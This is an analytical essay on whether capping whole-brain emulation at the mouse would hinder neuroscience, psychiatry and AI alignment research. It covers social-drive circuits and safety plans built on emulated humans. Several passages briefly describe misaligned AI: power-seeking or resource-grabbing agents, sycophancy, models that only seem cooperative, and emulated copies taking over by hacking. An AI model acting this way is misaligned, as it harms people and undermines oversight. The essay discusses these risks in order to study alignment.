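An Asian-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to image an entire human brain with X-rays at a resolution of 0.3 micrometers. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimeter a minute, at which scanning a whole brain continuously would take less than three years. The images should show where cells lie and where long fibers run, but not individual synapses. A cap that included scanning could therefore allow maps like this one and forbid only those detailed enough to base an emulation on.

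### A model of one patient's seizures

About 40 percent of patients with drug-resistant epilepsy still have seizures after surgery, according to the *EPINOV Clinical Trial* from EBRAINS, a European organization that provides data and modeling tools for brain research. That rate has barely improved in more than 50 years. The success of surgery depends heavily on finding the epileptogenic zone, the tissue where the seizures start.

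The Virtual Epileptic Patient is a computer model for locating that zone. As Freethink explains, researchers use a patient's MRI scans, EEG and recordings from electrodes inside the brain to adjust a general brain network until it resembles the patient's own. They simulate activity in this network to find where the seizures probably begin. They can also remove a piece of the virtual brain to predict what an operation would do. The model shows detail down to about one square millimeter of cortex, which in a real brain has tens of thousands of neurons beneath it.

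Researchers first compared the model's estimates with past operations. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reports that among patients who still had seizures, an average of 41 percent of the regions the model picked out counted as false positives, a higher share than among patients whose seizures had stopped. Some of these false positives may have been diseased tissue that the surgeons had left in place, which would count in the model's favor. Alternatively, some patients may have more complicated epilepsy, which is harder for both surgeons and models to locate.

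EPINOV, a trial at 11 French epilepsy centers, is a much better test. *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software VEP*, Veeva's copy of the trial's register entry, describes 356 participants randomly assigned to two groups. Surgeons have the model's results for only one group. Everyone knows which group a patient is in, so expectations could influence how patients and doctors judge the outcome. EBRAINS's *Medicine, AI, Simulation* reports that Viktor Jirsa, the organization's chief science officer and one of the model's developers, presented the first insights from the trial on December 9, 2025. EBRAINS's *Epinov trial*, the notice for that session, called the clinical results preliminary, so it is too early to credit the model with preventing seizures.

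If EPINOV succeeds, it will show that a model of one person's brain can be medically useful without simulating individual neurons. Emulating the same patient's brain might locate the epileptogenic zone more precisely, but a brain can be mapped at synaptic resolution only after death, so the emulation couldn't be used to plan that patient's surgery.

### Simulations the size of a human brain

Fudan University's human-scale simulation, called the Digital Twin Brain, contains individual neurons. Its builders used scans to estimate how dense the neurons are in blocks of brain three millimeters wide and how likely one block is to connect to another. They tuned a smaller version with 200 million neurons, then transferred its settings to the full model and adjusted them until the simulated blood-oxygen signals resembled those from people looking at images.

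Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulated signals correlated with the real ones at 0.75 across the cortex. After further training, the model's predictions of participants' emotional ratings of the images correlated with the actual ratings at 0.66. These are respectable results for a model of whole regions. But each block contains about 1.7 million neurons on average, and an enormous number of different arrangements could produce the same signal. A good match is therefore almost no evidence that the individual neurons behave like real ones.

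A Japanese team had earlier simulated a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, running 578 times slower than real time. To test it, they simulated a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, and checked the human-sized model against recordings from animals. The firing rate of the main output cells varied between 50 and 80 spikes a second, within the range measured in animals.

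### Brain tissue grown from patients' cells

Organoids are small clumps of brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, which they can make from a patient's skin. They typically reach 2 to 4 millimeters after about two months, according to *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Researchers use them to study early brain development and to test drugs for toxicity.

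For psychiatry, the great advantage of brain organoids is that they carry all the patient's gene variants, including the hundreds of small-effect variants that Hyman thinks no mouse can reproduce. Dixon and Muotri (2022) also note in *Advancing preclinical models of psychiatric disorders with human brain organoid cultures* that organoids develop something like the outer subventricular zone, a layer of dividing cells that helps build the primate cortex and that rodents lack.

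But an organoid resembles the brain of an embryo, and most mental illnesses appear much later. Organoids generally have no working blood supply, so cells deep inside them die, and they often lack important kinds of glial cell. They also vary from batch to batch. An organoid might show how a risk gene changes young neurons, but it can't have symptoms such as hearing voices. Dixon and Muotri point out that organoids also can't display behavior, which psychiatrists rely on for diagnosis.

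### What only an emulation could show

A ban on running whole emulations would leave all these methods legal. Broader versions of the cap would restrict some of them, as the last column shows.

| Method | Finest detail | Coverage | Cap that would restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque digital twins | single neurons, or 90-micrometer patches | parts of the visual cortex | a ban that included simulations |
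| Recordings during surgery | single spikes | up to about 100 neurons at once | none |
| Living human tissue | ion channels and synapses | a slice | none |
| Preserved human tissue | synapses | about one cubic millimeter | a ban on all scanning |
| Virtual Epileptic Patient | about one square millimeter of cortex | a patient's brain network | a ban on human brain models |
| Digital Twin Brain | simulated neurons, fitted to 3-millimeter blocks | whole brain | a ban on human brain models |
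| Organoids | single cells | a few millimeters of embryo-like tissue | none |

The Allen Institute expects a digital human brain to let scientists run countless virtual experiments without depending on real tissue, which is expensive and hard to get. Many of those experiments would need only part of the brain, and the basic cap allows partial emulations. But tracing a cause from a molecule to a thought would require a whole emulation.

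A depressed man given ketamine may, a few hours later, no longer think it would be pointless to call his sister. A psychiatrist can ask him what changed, a scan can show where blood flow in his brain changed, and researchers can study what the drug does to synapses in someone else's brain tissue. But these findings come from different brains and at very different levels of detail, and combining them doesn't explain how the drug's effect on his synapses changed his mind about calling.

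In a sufficiently detailed emulation of the man, researchers could see every neuron involved between the ketamine dose and the call. They could then restore his state from before the dose and block the receptors that ketamine blocks, but leave those in the hippocampus alone. If he no longer wanted to call, they would know that the drug's action in the hippocampus had mattered. They could repeat this for every other region, starting from the same state each time. An emulation of his hippocampus alone could show how ketamine changes it, but not why he calls.

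### Whether anyone could check a human emulation

All of this depends on the emulation being accurate, and researchers may never have the recordings to check that. Zanichelli and colleagues call recording every neuron in a human brain "permanently out of reach". They think the trade-off between coverage and detail is fundamental, not just a limit of today's technology.

Nobody has proved that this limit is permanent, but it could outlast everyone alive today. The number of neurons that scientists can record at once has doubled about every five years. If human recordings kept to that pace, starting from the 100 or so neurons that a probe can capture during surgery, they would take about 150 years to reach the 86 billion in a human brain. Optical methods have improved much faster in animals, but they aren't yet an option in people.

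The makers of a human emulation would therefore have to infer almost every neuron's function from its structure, using rules learned largely in animals. This makes the scientific payoff less certain, because those rules are most likely to fail for the features animals lack, which are what scientists most want to study by emulating people. For example, the network of interneurons that inhibit one another barely exists in mice and may help people hold things in working memory. If the makers got the strength of those connections wrong, they could still get a precise and plausible account of working memory, and might never find out that it was false.

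Researchers could test the animal rules on living human tissue before relying on them, and compare the finished emulation with recordings from surgical patients. The emulation's behavior would also be a useful check. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that behavior can't confirm that an emulation works for the right reasons, since different settings can produce the same output. That is a fair concern for a simple reflex, but an emulation is less likely to pass a memory test by luck. If it correctly described a childhood holiday that its makers knew nothing about, much of what the original brain had stored must have survived the scan and the guesswork.

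If a human emulation correctly remembered a holiday, that wouldn't show that its serotonin receptors respond properly to an antidepressant. An emulation that passed such memory tests would deserve more trust on questions about memory and wiring than on the effects of drugs, at least until researchers had checked its drug responses against those of many real patients.

A macaque emulation couldn't describe its childhood as a human one might, but it would be easier to check by experiment. Researchers can record from living macaques for months, choose where to put the electrodes and silence parts of the brain. If the emulation produced a surprising prediction about how the granular prefrontal cortex holds a plan, they could test it in a real animal. For basic neuroscience, giving up macaque emulation may be a more certain loss than giving up human emulation.

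## Studying mammalian social drives to help align AI

Some AI safety researchers are interested in structures deep in the brain that are much the same in mice and people, although the mouse is a poor guide to the granular prefrontal cortex. These researchers work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Mammals grow up to care for their young and seek out company without being trained to, and the researchers want to know how mammals' brains produce this behavior. Stopping emulation at the mouse would hinder this work far less than psychiatry, because the work mostly requires wiring maps and living animals.

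### A brain that trains itself

Chen and Macosko borrowed their two-part division of the brain from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who calls the parts the learning subsystem and the steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It can do very little at birth, but over a lifetime it learns to model the world and make plans. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely determine its circuits, and it supplies innate reflexes and the reward signals that train the learning subsystem. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reports Byrnes's estimate that about 96 percent of the brain learns from scratch.

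Adam Marblestone, a co-founder of the nonprofit Convergent Research, explains the theory in the magazine Asterisk. He thinks AI developers have largely worked out how a network should learn but know much less about what to reward it for. A squirrel's cortex is built much like a person's, but different innate rewards train squirrels to bury nuts and people to deceive each other.

The hard part is explaining how a fixed circuit can reward something that an animal learns about only later. Marblestone imagines feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The bad feeling comes largely from the steering subsystem, which has no representation of a scientist or of admiration. Those concepts form in the cortex during life, and no gene could specify in advance which neurons will represent them.

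Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors make the connection. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum. Each takes input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one steering signal, such as the one for crying or for fleeing a predator. When the real signal arrives, inputs that helped predict it grow stronger and the others weaken. Eventually a thought alone can set off the prediction, and the steering subsystem can respond to the prediction without representing what the thought is about. For example, a baby laughs when tickled because she senses a little danger while being basically safe. As she grows, the assessor for laughter comes to respond to more abstract versions of the same combination, until she laughs at an awkward remark.

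Anyone building an AI that keeps learning as the brain does would face the same difficulty. The AI would form concepts its designers hadn't foreseen, so they couldn't list the situations in which it should feel something like shame or a wish for approval. Byrnes wants to find the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them and install them in the AI. Designers would also want to know which drives to leave out. Mineault and colleagues mention aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy.

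The best evidence that brains compute rewards from learned material comes from songbirds. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected and less when it is worse, even though the bird gets no external reward. When it sings to a potential mate, these error signals fade. This fits Byrnes's theory well, but it doesn't show that people have a Thought Assessor for shame, and Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

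### Mammalian value systems

Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay had already suggested looking to other mammals for help with alignment. They started from a plan in which an AI begins unsure of what people value and learns it by watching them. Such an AI needs a first guess, and a bad one could be harmful. They imagine a household robot that cooks the family pet for dinner because it notices that the pet is nutritious but doesn't realize that anyone loves it. An AI with a better first guess would need fewer examples and make fewer mistakes of this kind.

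Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose basing an AI's first guess about human values on what mammals have in common. They divide human values into the values all mammals share, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the shared part, they use the seven emotional systems listed by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The circuits for most of these run through the hypothalamus, the amygdala and the midbrain. Sarma and Hay stress that mammalian values are not the same as human values. They expect an AI that starts with the mammalian ones to learn the rest from books, films and human behavior.

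They also hope the shared drives would help an AI resolve conflicts between people. If one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, one may like spice and the other noodles, and Thai food would suit them both. But two mammals with identical drives can still want the same territory or the same mate. Panksepp's list also includes rage as well as care, so somebody would still have to decide which of the seven drives an AI should have, and they couldn't work that out from mouse anatomy.

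### Five brains for $150 million

Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who runs the brain-mapping nonprofit E11 Bio, want the US Congress to fund complete maps of these circuits. IFP, a Washington think tank, published their proposal for a five-year, $150 million project, with $50 million for equipment and $100 million for running costs. They think that new methods could cut the price of a whole mouse connectome from a billion dollars to about $30 million, and that each further brain would cost less.

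The five brains would come from four species, although the proposal refers to five: a male and a female laboratory mouse; a prairie vole, which forms monogamous pairs; a tree shrew, which is territorial and more closely related to primates than the others are; and a naked mole-rat, which lives in highly cooperative colonies. Researchers would look for reward circuits that all these animals share and for differences that match their social lives. A circuit found in every species might be part of the basic mammalian design, while one that is much larger in the vole might be involved in lasting attachment.

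The schedule is very ambitious. Marblestone and Payne would release a trial volume of ten cubic millimeters in the first year and a complete male mouse connectome by the end of the second, whereas Sven Dorkenwald expects a mouse connectome to take 10 to 15 years. In the third year they would label the reward circuits and release a viewer that any AI laboratory could use. The other three species would follow in the fourth year, along with a public event at which alignment researchers would search the maps for useful circuits. They would spend the final year finishing the datasets and planning what to do with them.

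These milestones are all datasets, tools or meetings. The project could meet them all without anyone learning whether the maps make an AI safer. A test of that would be to turn a difference between two species into a reward function, train one AI with it and another without it, and see which treats others better in situations that neither encountered in training.

With only one vole, researchers also couldn't tell which traits were typical of voles and which were peculiar to that animal. Prairie voles also differ from mice in many ways besides monogamy. Meadow voles are close relatives that don't form lasting pairs, so comparing several animals from each vole species would probably reveal more about attachment than comparing one vole with one mole-rat. The five brains would still be very useful to neuroscientists, who don't have a complete map of any mammal's reward circuitry.

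### What social circuits look like in mice

Neuroscientists have already found some of these circuits without a complete map. Liu, Rahman and colleagues at Harvard studied something like loneliness in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025). They separated adult female mice that had grown up together, kept them alone for up to five days and filmed them for ten minutes when they met again. In all six strains they tested, the mice spent more time together after isolation. The effect grew with the length of the separation. In the most sensitive strain, one hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

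The team then recorded neurons in part of the hypothalamus, the medial preoptic nucleus. Some were active while a mouse was alone and fell silent as soon as she had company, and others did the opposite. When the researchers used light to switch on the "isolation" neurons in ten mice living in a group, the mice sought contact even though they already had enough company. Mice also avoided a chamber where the light came on, which suggests that the signal is unpleasant. Silencing the same neurons in eight isolated mice made them less eager for company afterwards. The mice needed touch to satisfy the drive, while sight made little difference.

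This drive works like hunger, growing with deprivation and fading once the animal has had enough. Mineault and colleagues think an AI with drives of this kind might be safer. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. If each paperclip were worth less to it than the last, it would have less reason to keep making them. But that may not restrain an AI that plans ahead. Hunger goes away after dinner, yet people still clear forests for farmland to secure next year's dinners. An AI could likewise seize a great deal to guarantee that its modest needs would always be met.

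UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* describes a 2026 test of the old idea that helping evolved from parenting. Mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults. When researchers silenced the neurons that had been active around pups, the mice comforted adults less. These neurons lie in the medial preoptic area, which also contains Liu's isolation neurons. Caring for pups and comforting adults both released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a reward area.

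In *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026) injected a painful component of bee venom into the back of a mouse's neck, where it couldn't lick itself, and returned it to a cagemate. The cagemate groomed it and licked the injury, with grooming making up 72 percent of the care. The researchers traced this behavior to a chain of three brain regions. Neurons in the hypothalamus release vasopressin into part of the amygdala, and the cells there that respond to it send signals to a dopamine area. In brain slices, vasopressin made 22 of 26 of these amygdala cells fire more. Mice without the cells helped less, and switching the cells on made mice groom even a cagemate that wasn't in pain.

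It is less clear that the mice were trying to help. When Geng and colleagues switched on the amygdala cells in a mouse that was alone, it made licking movements at nothing, so part of the circuit seems to drive the licking itself. A drug that blocks the stress response also made mice help less, which suggests that they were partly relieving their own distress. That motive would be dangerous to copy into an AI, because an AI that disliked seeing people suffer could avoid looking at them instead of helping. When the mice could choose, however, they spent more time with a cagemate in pain than with a healthy one.

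Similar doubts apply to a famous experiment in which mice pulled the tongues out of unconscious cagemates' mouths, apparently to revive them. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse’s intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, points out that the unconscious mice and the dead mice, which got the same treatment, lay on their backs, while the "sleeping" mice, which got little attention, lay on their bellies. The helpers may have been grooming a mouth that was unusually easy to reach. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* found that pulling the tongue speeds up waking, but that doesn't show that mice do it for that reason. Arakawa adds that if we interpret tongue-pulling as kindness, we should also be ready to interpret it as murder when mice eat each other, as they sometimes do.

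Experiments on rats have separated the wish to help from the wish for company. *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that rats freed a trapped rat even when they couldn't meet it afterwards, and freed strangers from another group as readily as familiar rats. Activity in the nucleus accumbens wasn't necessary for this. So the dopamine release at UCLA may accompany some kinds of helping without driving helping in general. Even rodents may have no single circuit for kindness that we could find and copy.

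### Whether human instincts match

Parental care offers the strongest reason to think these findings apply to people. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* reports that damage to the medial preoptic area disrupts parental care in rats, mice, sheep and marmosets. Because the area plays the same role in such different mammals, it very likely plays a similar one in humans.

But mice and humans can share a brain region without sharing the same drives. Many groups of neurons in the human hypothalamus have no match in the mouse atlas, and Byrnes worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. Liu's mice needed touch, whereas a lonely person can get some comfort from a phone call. Much of Byrnes's recent work is about a drive to feel liked and admired, which he connects with the pursuit of prestige, and it isn't obvious what experiment on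 a mouse would reveal that drive.

His later account of compassion also depends on something mice may do only crudely. He suggests that when we think about what someone else is feeling, we briefly and involuntarily feel an echo of it, and that innate circuits respond to the echo. This makes a friend's pain feel bad to us, and the same mechanism produces spite when the other person is an enemy. Geng's mice, whose stress levels came to match those of their cagemates, may have a simple version of this. But they shared a cage with the animal in pain, while a person can feel compassion for a character in a novel.

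If the important drives are unique to humans, researchers would still have a good way to look for them under a mouse cap. The human hypothalamus is about the size of an almond, only somewhat bigger than a whole mouse brain. A laboratory that could map five small mammals could probably map a human hypothalamus, and the basic cap allows human scans. A wider cap that banned scanning would do far more harm to this research than one that banned only running the emulation.

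### Whether a map would be enough

A connectome would show which cells can influence the reward system. That would be a big advance in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where nobody has studied most of the hundreds of small cell groups in detail. Byrnes favors mapping the brain partly because he expects it to reveal more about these innate circuits than about how the cortex learns. But he thinks researchers would still have to interpret the map and do follow-up experiments.

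Logeman, Horvath and colleagues (2025), in *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, found that male hormones change the properties of neurons involved in parental care so that these neurons promote attacks on pups instead. The same wiring diagram could therefore belong to an animal that cares for its young or to one that kills them. Liu and colleagues found something similar in two strains of mouse with about the same number of isolation neurons. The neurons were more active in the strain that felt isolation much more strongly. Experience matters too. According to *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice*, mice that a partner has comforted after stress later spend more time grooming stressed partners themselves.

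Researchers can get some of the missing information by recording dopamine neurons. In the standard theory, these signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got:

error = reward + (discount × value expected next) − value expected before

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If researchers can measure the error and estimate the two expected values, they can solve for the reward. Suppose a thirsty mouse expects a drink worth 2 units and nothing after it. If its dopamine neurons signal an error of +3, the drink must have been worth 5. Mineault and colleagues think this method could help reveal the brain's real reward function, but they warn that dopamine neurons don't all carry the same signal (even flies have about 20 kinds of these neurons) and that what they signal depends on the animal's state.

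Mineault and colleagues are more doubtful about inferring the brain's goals by training artificial networks on different tasks and seeing which network best matches brain activity. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English matched the brain activity of English speakers equally well, although the listeners knew no German. Inferring rewards from behavior alone has a similar weakness, since different rewards can lead to the same behavior. They recommend combining behavior, recordings and anatomy, and comparing the oldest drives across mammals.

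A running mouse emulation would make social drives much easier to study. Researchers could change the hormone levels while keeping the wiring the same, or switch off one reward signal from birth and see what kind of adult developed. A stripped-down emulation wouldn't be enough, and the mouse would need other mice it could touch, so this research would mean emulating several mice and sometimes isolating or hurting them, all of which the cap would allow.

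### Whether it matters for language models

The biggest doubt about this approach is whether future AI will be enough like a brain. Byrnes expects large language models to plateau before they transform the world, and a more brain-like kind of AI to replace them. Marblestone admits in Asterisk that if language models turn out to be sufficient, we can learn little about AI safety from Byrnes's theory. Language models have kept improving rapidly, so Byrnes's prediction looks less likely than when he made it, though he could still be right about what comes next.

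In the proposal to Congress, Marblestone and Payne are much less cautious. They promise "a template for embedding pro-social circuits in frontier AI models", but they don't explain how anyone would put a circuit from the hypothalamus into a language model. Marblestone's warning in Asterisk against overselling the idea is a better guide to what the money would buy. He says there that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

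Language models also avoid much of the problem that Thought Assessors are supposed to solve. Evolution couldn't define a drive in terms of friends or promises, because a newborn's brain has no such concepts. A language model has learned both concepts from text, so its developers can write that it should keep its promises. But a model can know what a promise is and still not keep one. Marblestone and Payne compare a model trained through human ratings to a sociopath who has learned to seem cooperative. Companies also train language models with rewards, so they still have to decide what to reward, and they might learn something from an animal whose concern for others lasts when nobody is watching.

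Engineers could most easily borrow general principles, such as using several competing rewards, letting each one fade once it is satisfied, and judging a plan before acting on it. They can try these now; *Artificial Id* (2026), for example, proposes giving AI agents a source of drive separate from their reasoning. It compares this design to biology in function, not mechanism, and its experiment doesn't test the complete design. If only general principles carry over, AI safety doesn't need a connectome. The case for mapping depends on the details of real circuits mattering in artificial systems, which nobody has yet shown.

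Byrnes worked out his accounts of compassion and the wish for admiration from existing research and everyday experience, without a connectome of any mammal. At the start of 2025 he paused that project to think about what reward function a brain-like AI should have. Better maps would help him test his ideas about the brain, but they wouldn't answer that question.

### What a mouse could reveal about human values

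The mouse is informative mainly about the first of Sarma and Hay's three parts, mammalian drives. Researchers can already switch social need and care on and off in mice, and a mouse emulation should show how such drives compete and how they shape what a young animal learns. We would learn little from it about human cognition beyond how a small piece of cortex learns, and nothing about values that come from culture, but an AI can learn those values from what people have written.

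The three-part division may overstate how much mice can teach us about human values, however. In their first version, Sarma and Hay treated everything innate in our values, apart from our cognition, as something we share with other mammals. Two years later, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) offered another version with a separate category for innate rewards that have developed further in humans, such as belonging to a group, telling stories and giving gifts. Studying mice can't show how those work. A map of the human hypothalamus and brainstem might reveal some of the circuits involved. The cap would allow researchers to make that map, but not to run a whole human brain to see how those circuits make a child want to give someone a present.

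## AI safety plans that need an emulated human

Stopping brain emulation at the mouse would still let researchers map human drives, but it would rule out every AI safety plan that needs a running human emulation. One plan is to copy trustworthy people and have the copies work on AI safety. Another is to emulate a person and then make the emulation smarter, in the hope of producing a superintelligence that still has human values. The least ambitious is to study human values in an emulation and use the findings to align an ordinary AI.

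Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as a possible source of software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". It says the strategy could work only if advanced AI was not imminent, a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and that effort didn't create new dangers. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, was one of the workshop's organizers. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes a follow-up workshop that compared four ways neuroscience might help align AI: detailed digital human brains, cheaper models built from partial or animal data, brain-computer interfaces, and giving AI human social traits. Stopping emulation at the mouse would clearly rule out only the first of these.

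The most detailed case against all three plans is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Pulse Augur, a news aggregator, lists its author as the LessWrong user djbinder, who made many of the estimates with the help of Anthropic's Claude and calls them rough. The memo covers only the period in which people first build AI that matches and then surpasses them, and it doesn't address the moral status of emulations.

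### Copying people worth trusting

The most optimistic argument for copying people comes from Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which is based on joint work with Carl Shulman. Salamon imagines an arms race in which one side emulates people four years before its nearest rival, about the same lead she says the United States had with the atomic bomb. If that side's computers can run the copies at 1,000 times human speed, the copies have 4,000 years of working time to design a safe AI.

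Salamon sees other advantages in copying. Many copies of one person should find it easier to cooperate than the same number of strangers. A laboratory could start the same person over and over, learn exactly how they behave in a particular job, and give them only that job. It could also save a copy of the person at their most productive and go back to it whenever they got tired or changed. She compares this to Foucault's Panopticon and accepts that moral objections might prevent it. The copies would be people, and at the 2023 workshop the philosopher Robert Long presented emulations as an easy case for AI welfare because they are so similar to humans.

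Salamon also thinks a world with emulations would soon change. If human researchers can design advanced AI, faster copies of them can design it sooner. A dictator could restore loyal subjects from a saved file whenever their loyalty slipped, and copies of one ambitious person could take over by hacking or by outcompeting everyone else. She still guesses that emulation would improve humanity's chances.

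Nick Bostrom is more doubtful. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, he thinks emulating people first would mean two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and another to AI. The second should be less explosive, because the world would already have many fast digital minds, and they would be closer in ability to the AI they had to control. He concludes that emulation probably makes the first transition safer, but that it's unclear whether this makes up for the risk of a second.

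A copy of a trusted person is also a file that someone could steal. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favor developing emulation in the open, provided the computers that run it can be kept secure. If computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable, they think openness may make emulation more dangerous. The copying plan needs security more than most plans do, because the stolen copy would be an expert who knows the laboratory's safety work, and the thief could restart it after every refusal.

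### Making an emulated person smarter

Bostrom calls the second plan augmentation. As *Superintelligence 14* summarizes it, developers start with a creature that already has good motives and make it smarter, instead of designing good motives from scratch. This is attractive because nobody knows how to write down what people value, but a faithful copy of a human brain would already contain those values. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Daniel Eth argued in 2017 that emulation is likely the best path to safe AI, especially if the people emulated are unusually moral. One working group at the 2024 workshop hoped for "aligned by default" entities with superhuman abilities.

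Eon, the company behind the virtual fly, goes further in *Upload the Human*, claiming that "a digital human is aligned by definition" and that uploading is the only credible path to aligned superintelligence. The first claim is true only if "aligned" means having the values of some human being, a definition that Stalin would meet. If it means pursuing what people in general want, an emulation is no more aligned by definition than a new president, whose power voters limit for that reason.

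*AGI Safety Literature Review* points out that an emulation of a good person might behave less morally than the original, because it would have different abilities and live in a very different environment. Bostrom doubts that human nature is a good template. He adds that although we understand ordinary people fairly well, we would know much less about how a modified emulation would behave. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, recounts that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, suggested at a 2019 workshop that giving up part of an emulation's humanity might make it more capable. If so, competition would reward the changes that the plan needs to avoid.

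The memo's objection is that small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, and making someone much smarter is a far bigger change. Its author expects the effects to be harder to interpret than those of changing an AI when engineers control its design.

Supporters could answer that engineers would upgrade the person in small steps, and that saved earlier versions could judge each step and reject it if necessary. That would probably catch a sudden change for the worse, but it would be less reliable against slow drift, because each step might look harmless and every judge would be a little less intelligent than the version it was judging.

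In Bradley and Saad's story, an emulated person named Emma passes intelligence benchmarks that trigger safety requirements. Her makers then try to ensure that she pursues no unwanted goals and that she effectively pursues the goals they approve of. If developers had to test and correct an emulated person as they would any other powerful AI, they would lose much of the reason for starting with a person, and they would be testing and correcting someone who can suffer.

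### A working specimen of human values

The third plan needs fewer emulations and could work with slow ones. Researchers, or an AI they were training, would study how one person's emulated brain makes judgments. They could rerun the same dilemma with one detail changed and compare the neural activity behind each answer. An AI trained on what people say about their values learns only their conclusions. Studying an emulation could teach it how people reach those conclusions, which might help it do better on questions nobody has asked yet.

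Language models are a serious alternative to an emulated human, because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing and anyone can question them cheaply. According to the memo, they already contain a rich model of human values and moral reasoning, and an emulation would be unlikely to add much in the early stages of an AI transition. Living people can also answer surveys and take part in experiments, while scanning a brain in enough detail to emulate it kills the person. All this is plausible, but the memo cites no test of how well language models capture people's values.

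Human writing covers millions of people across cultures and centuries, but it leaves out most of what they never said or wouldn't admit. An emulation would include private reactions, but only one person's, so researchers would have to scan many people if values vary a lot between them.

An emulation would also show what a person does, which isn't always better evidence of their values than what they write. Suppose a man writes that he would report a colleague who stole from a charity, but keeps quiet when the thief turns out to be his closest friend. A language model might learn only the principle. An emulation of him, placed in a convincing virtual office, would keep quiet as he did. Many people would want an AI to follow the principle. Researchers would also have to deceive the emulation to observe its silence, as Emma's makers deceived her.

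The strongest use for a specimen would be to find out what someone would value after thinking for much longer. One approach Bostrom discusses is to have an AI work out what people would want on reflection instead of what they want now. Researchers could take an emulation of one person from the same starting point through the same arguments in ten different orders and see whether it always reached the same conclusion. Nobody can do that with a living person or a library. But the memo's author calls long reflection the hardest case to emulate, speed up and validate. Even at five times human speed, the top speed the memo allows, ten years of thought would take two years.

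Researchers could find out now how much they would lose without an emulated human. They could ask several hundred people difficult moral questions, have them spend six months reading and arguing about them, and then ask again. If a language model given only the first answers could predict the second ones, an emulation would add little to what researchers could already learn from the model about reflection. If the model failed, the study would provide data for improving it.

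Capping brain emulation at the mouse would still let an AI examine a stored scan of a human brain, which could become a loophole. To work out from the scan what the person would choose, a sufficiently capable AI might have to calculate step by step what their neurons would do, which is very close to running the emulation.

### What one copy would cost

The memo estimates that emulating one person would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that many AI companies use, or the equivalent. The estimate starts from 170 trillion synapses. A simple program would update each one 10,000 times a second, which would take at least 400,000 chips, mostly to move data in and out of memory fast enough. But neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9 percent of those updates would change nothing. Updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it would make the whole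 simulation 10 to 50 times faster.

After that, the main problem is memory. The program must store the state of every synapse, even inactive ones, and each chip holds only 80 gigabytes. The memo's three cases differ mainly in how many of the weakest synapses engineers could delete.

| Case | Synapses deleted | Memory (petabytes) | Chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | none | about 3.5 | about 40,000 | about $80,000 |
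| Central | a moderate share | about 2 | about 20,000 | about $40,000 |
| Optimistic | most | about 1 | about 10,000 | about $20,000 |

Nobody has tested what happens when a large number of weak synapses are deleted from a detailed brain simulation. The usual $40,000 figure is therefore based on the assumption that a person would remain the same person after the deletion. Without that assumption, the price is $80,000.

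According to the memo, an emulation would run at one to five times human speed. Its neurons need updating every 100 microseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. At human speed they have 100 microseconds for each step, and at five times human speed they have 20. Calculating the neurons' activity takes about 11 microseconds, which leaves a little time for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, a step would last 10 microseconds and the chips couldn't finish the calculation. Salamon's 1,000-fold speedup would allow a tenth of a microsecond per step, much less than a message takes to cross the network and return. At five times human speed, her four-year lead would provide 20 years of work instead of 4,000.

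A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so an emulation running at human speed for $40,000 an hour would cost 200 times as much. If it ran at five times human speed at the same hourly cost, it would cost 40 times as much as the professional for the same work. The same 20,000 chips could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Eon hopes to charge $7 million per upload in its second year, which would pay for only about a week of running time at $40,000 an hour, and $100,000 in its sixth, which would pay for two and a half hours.

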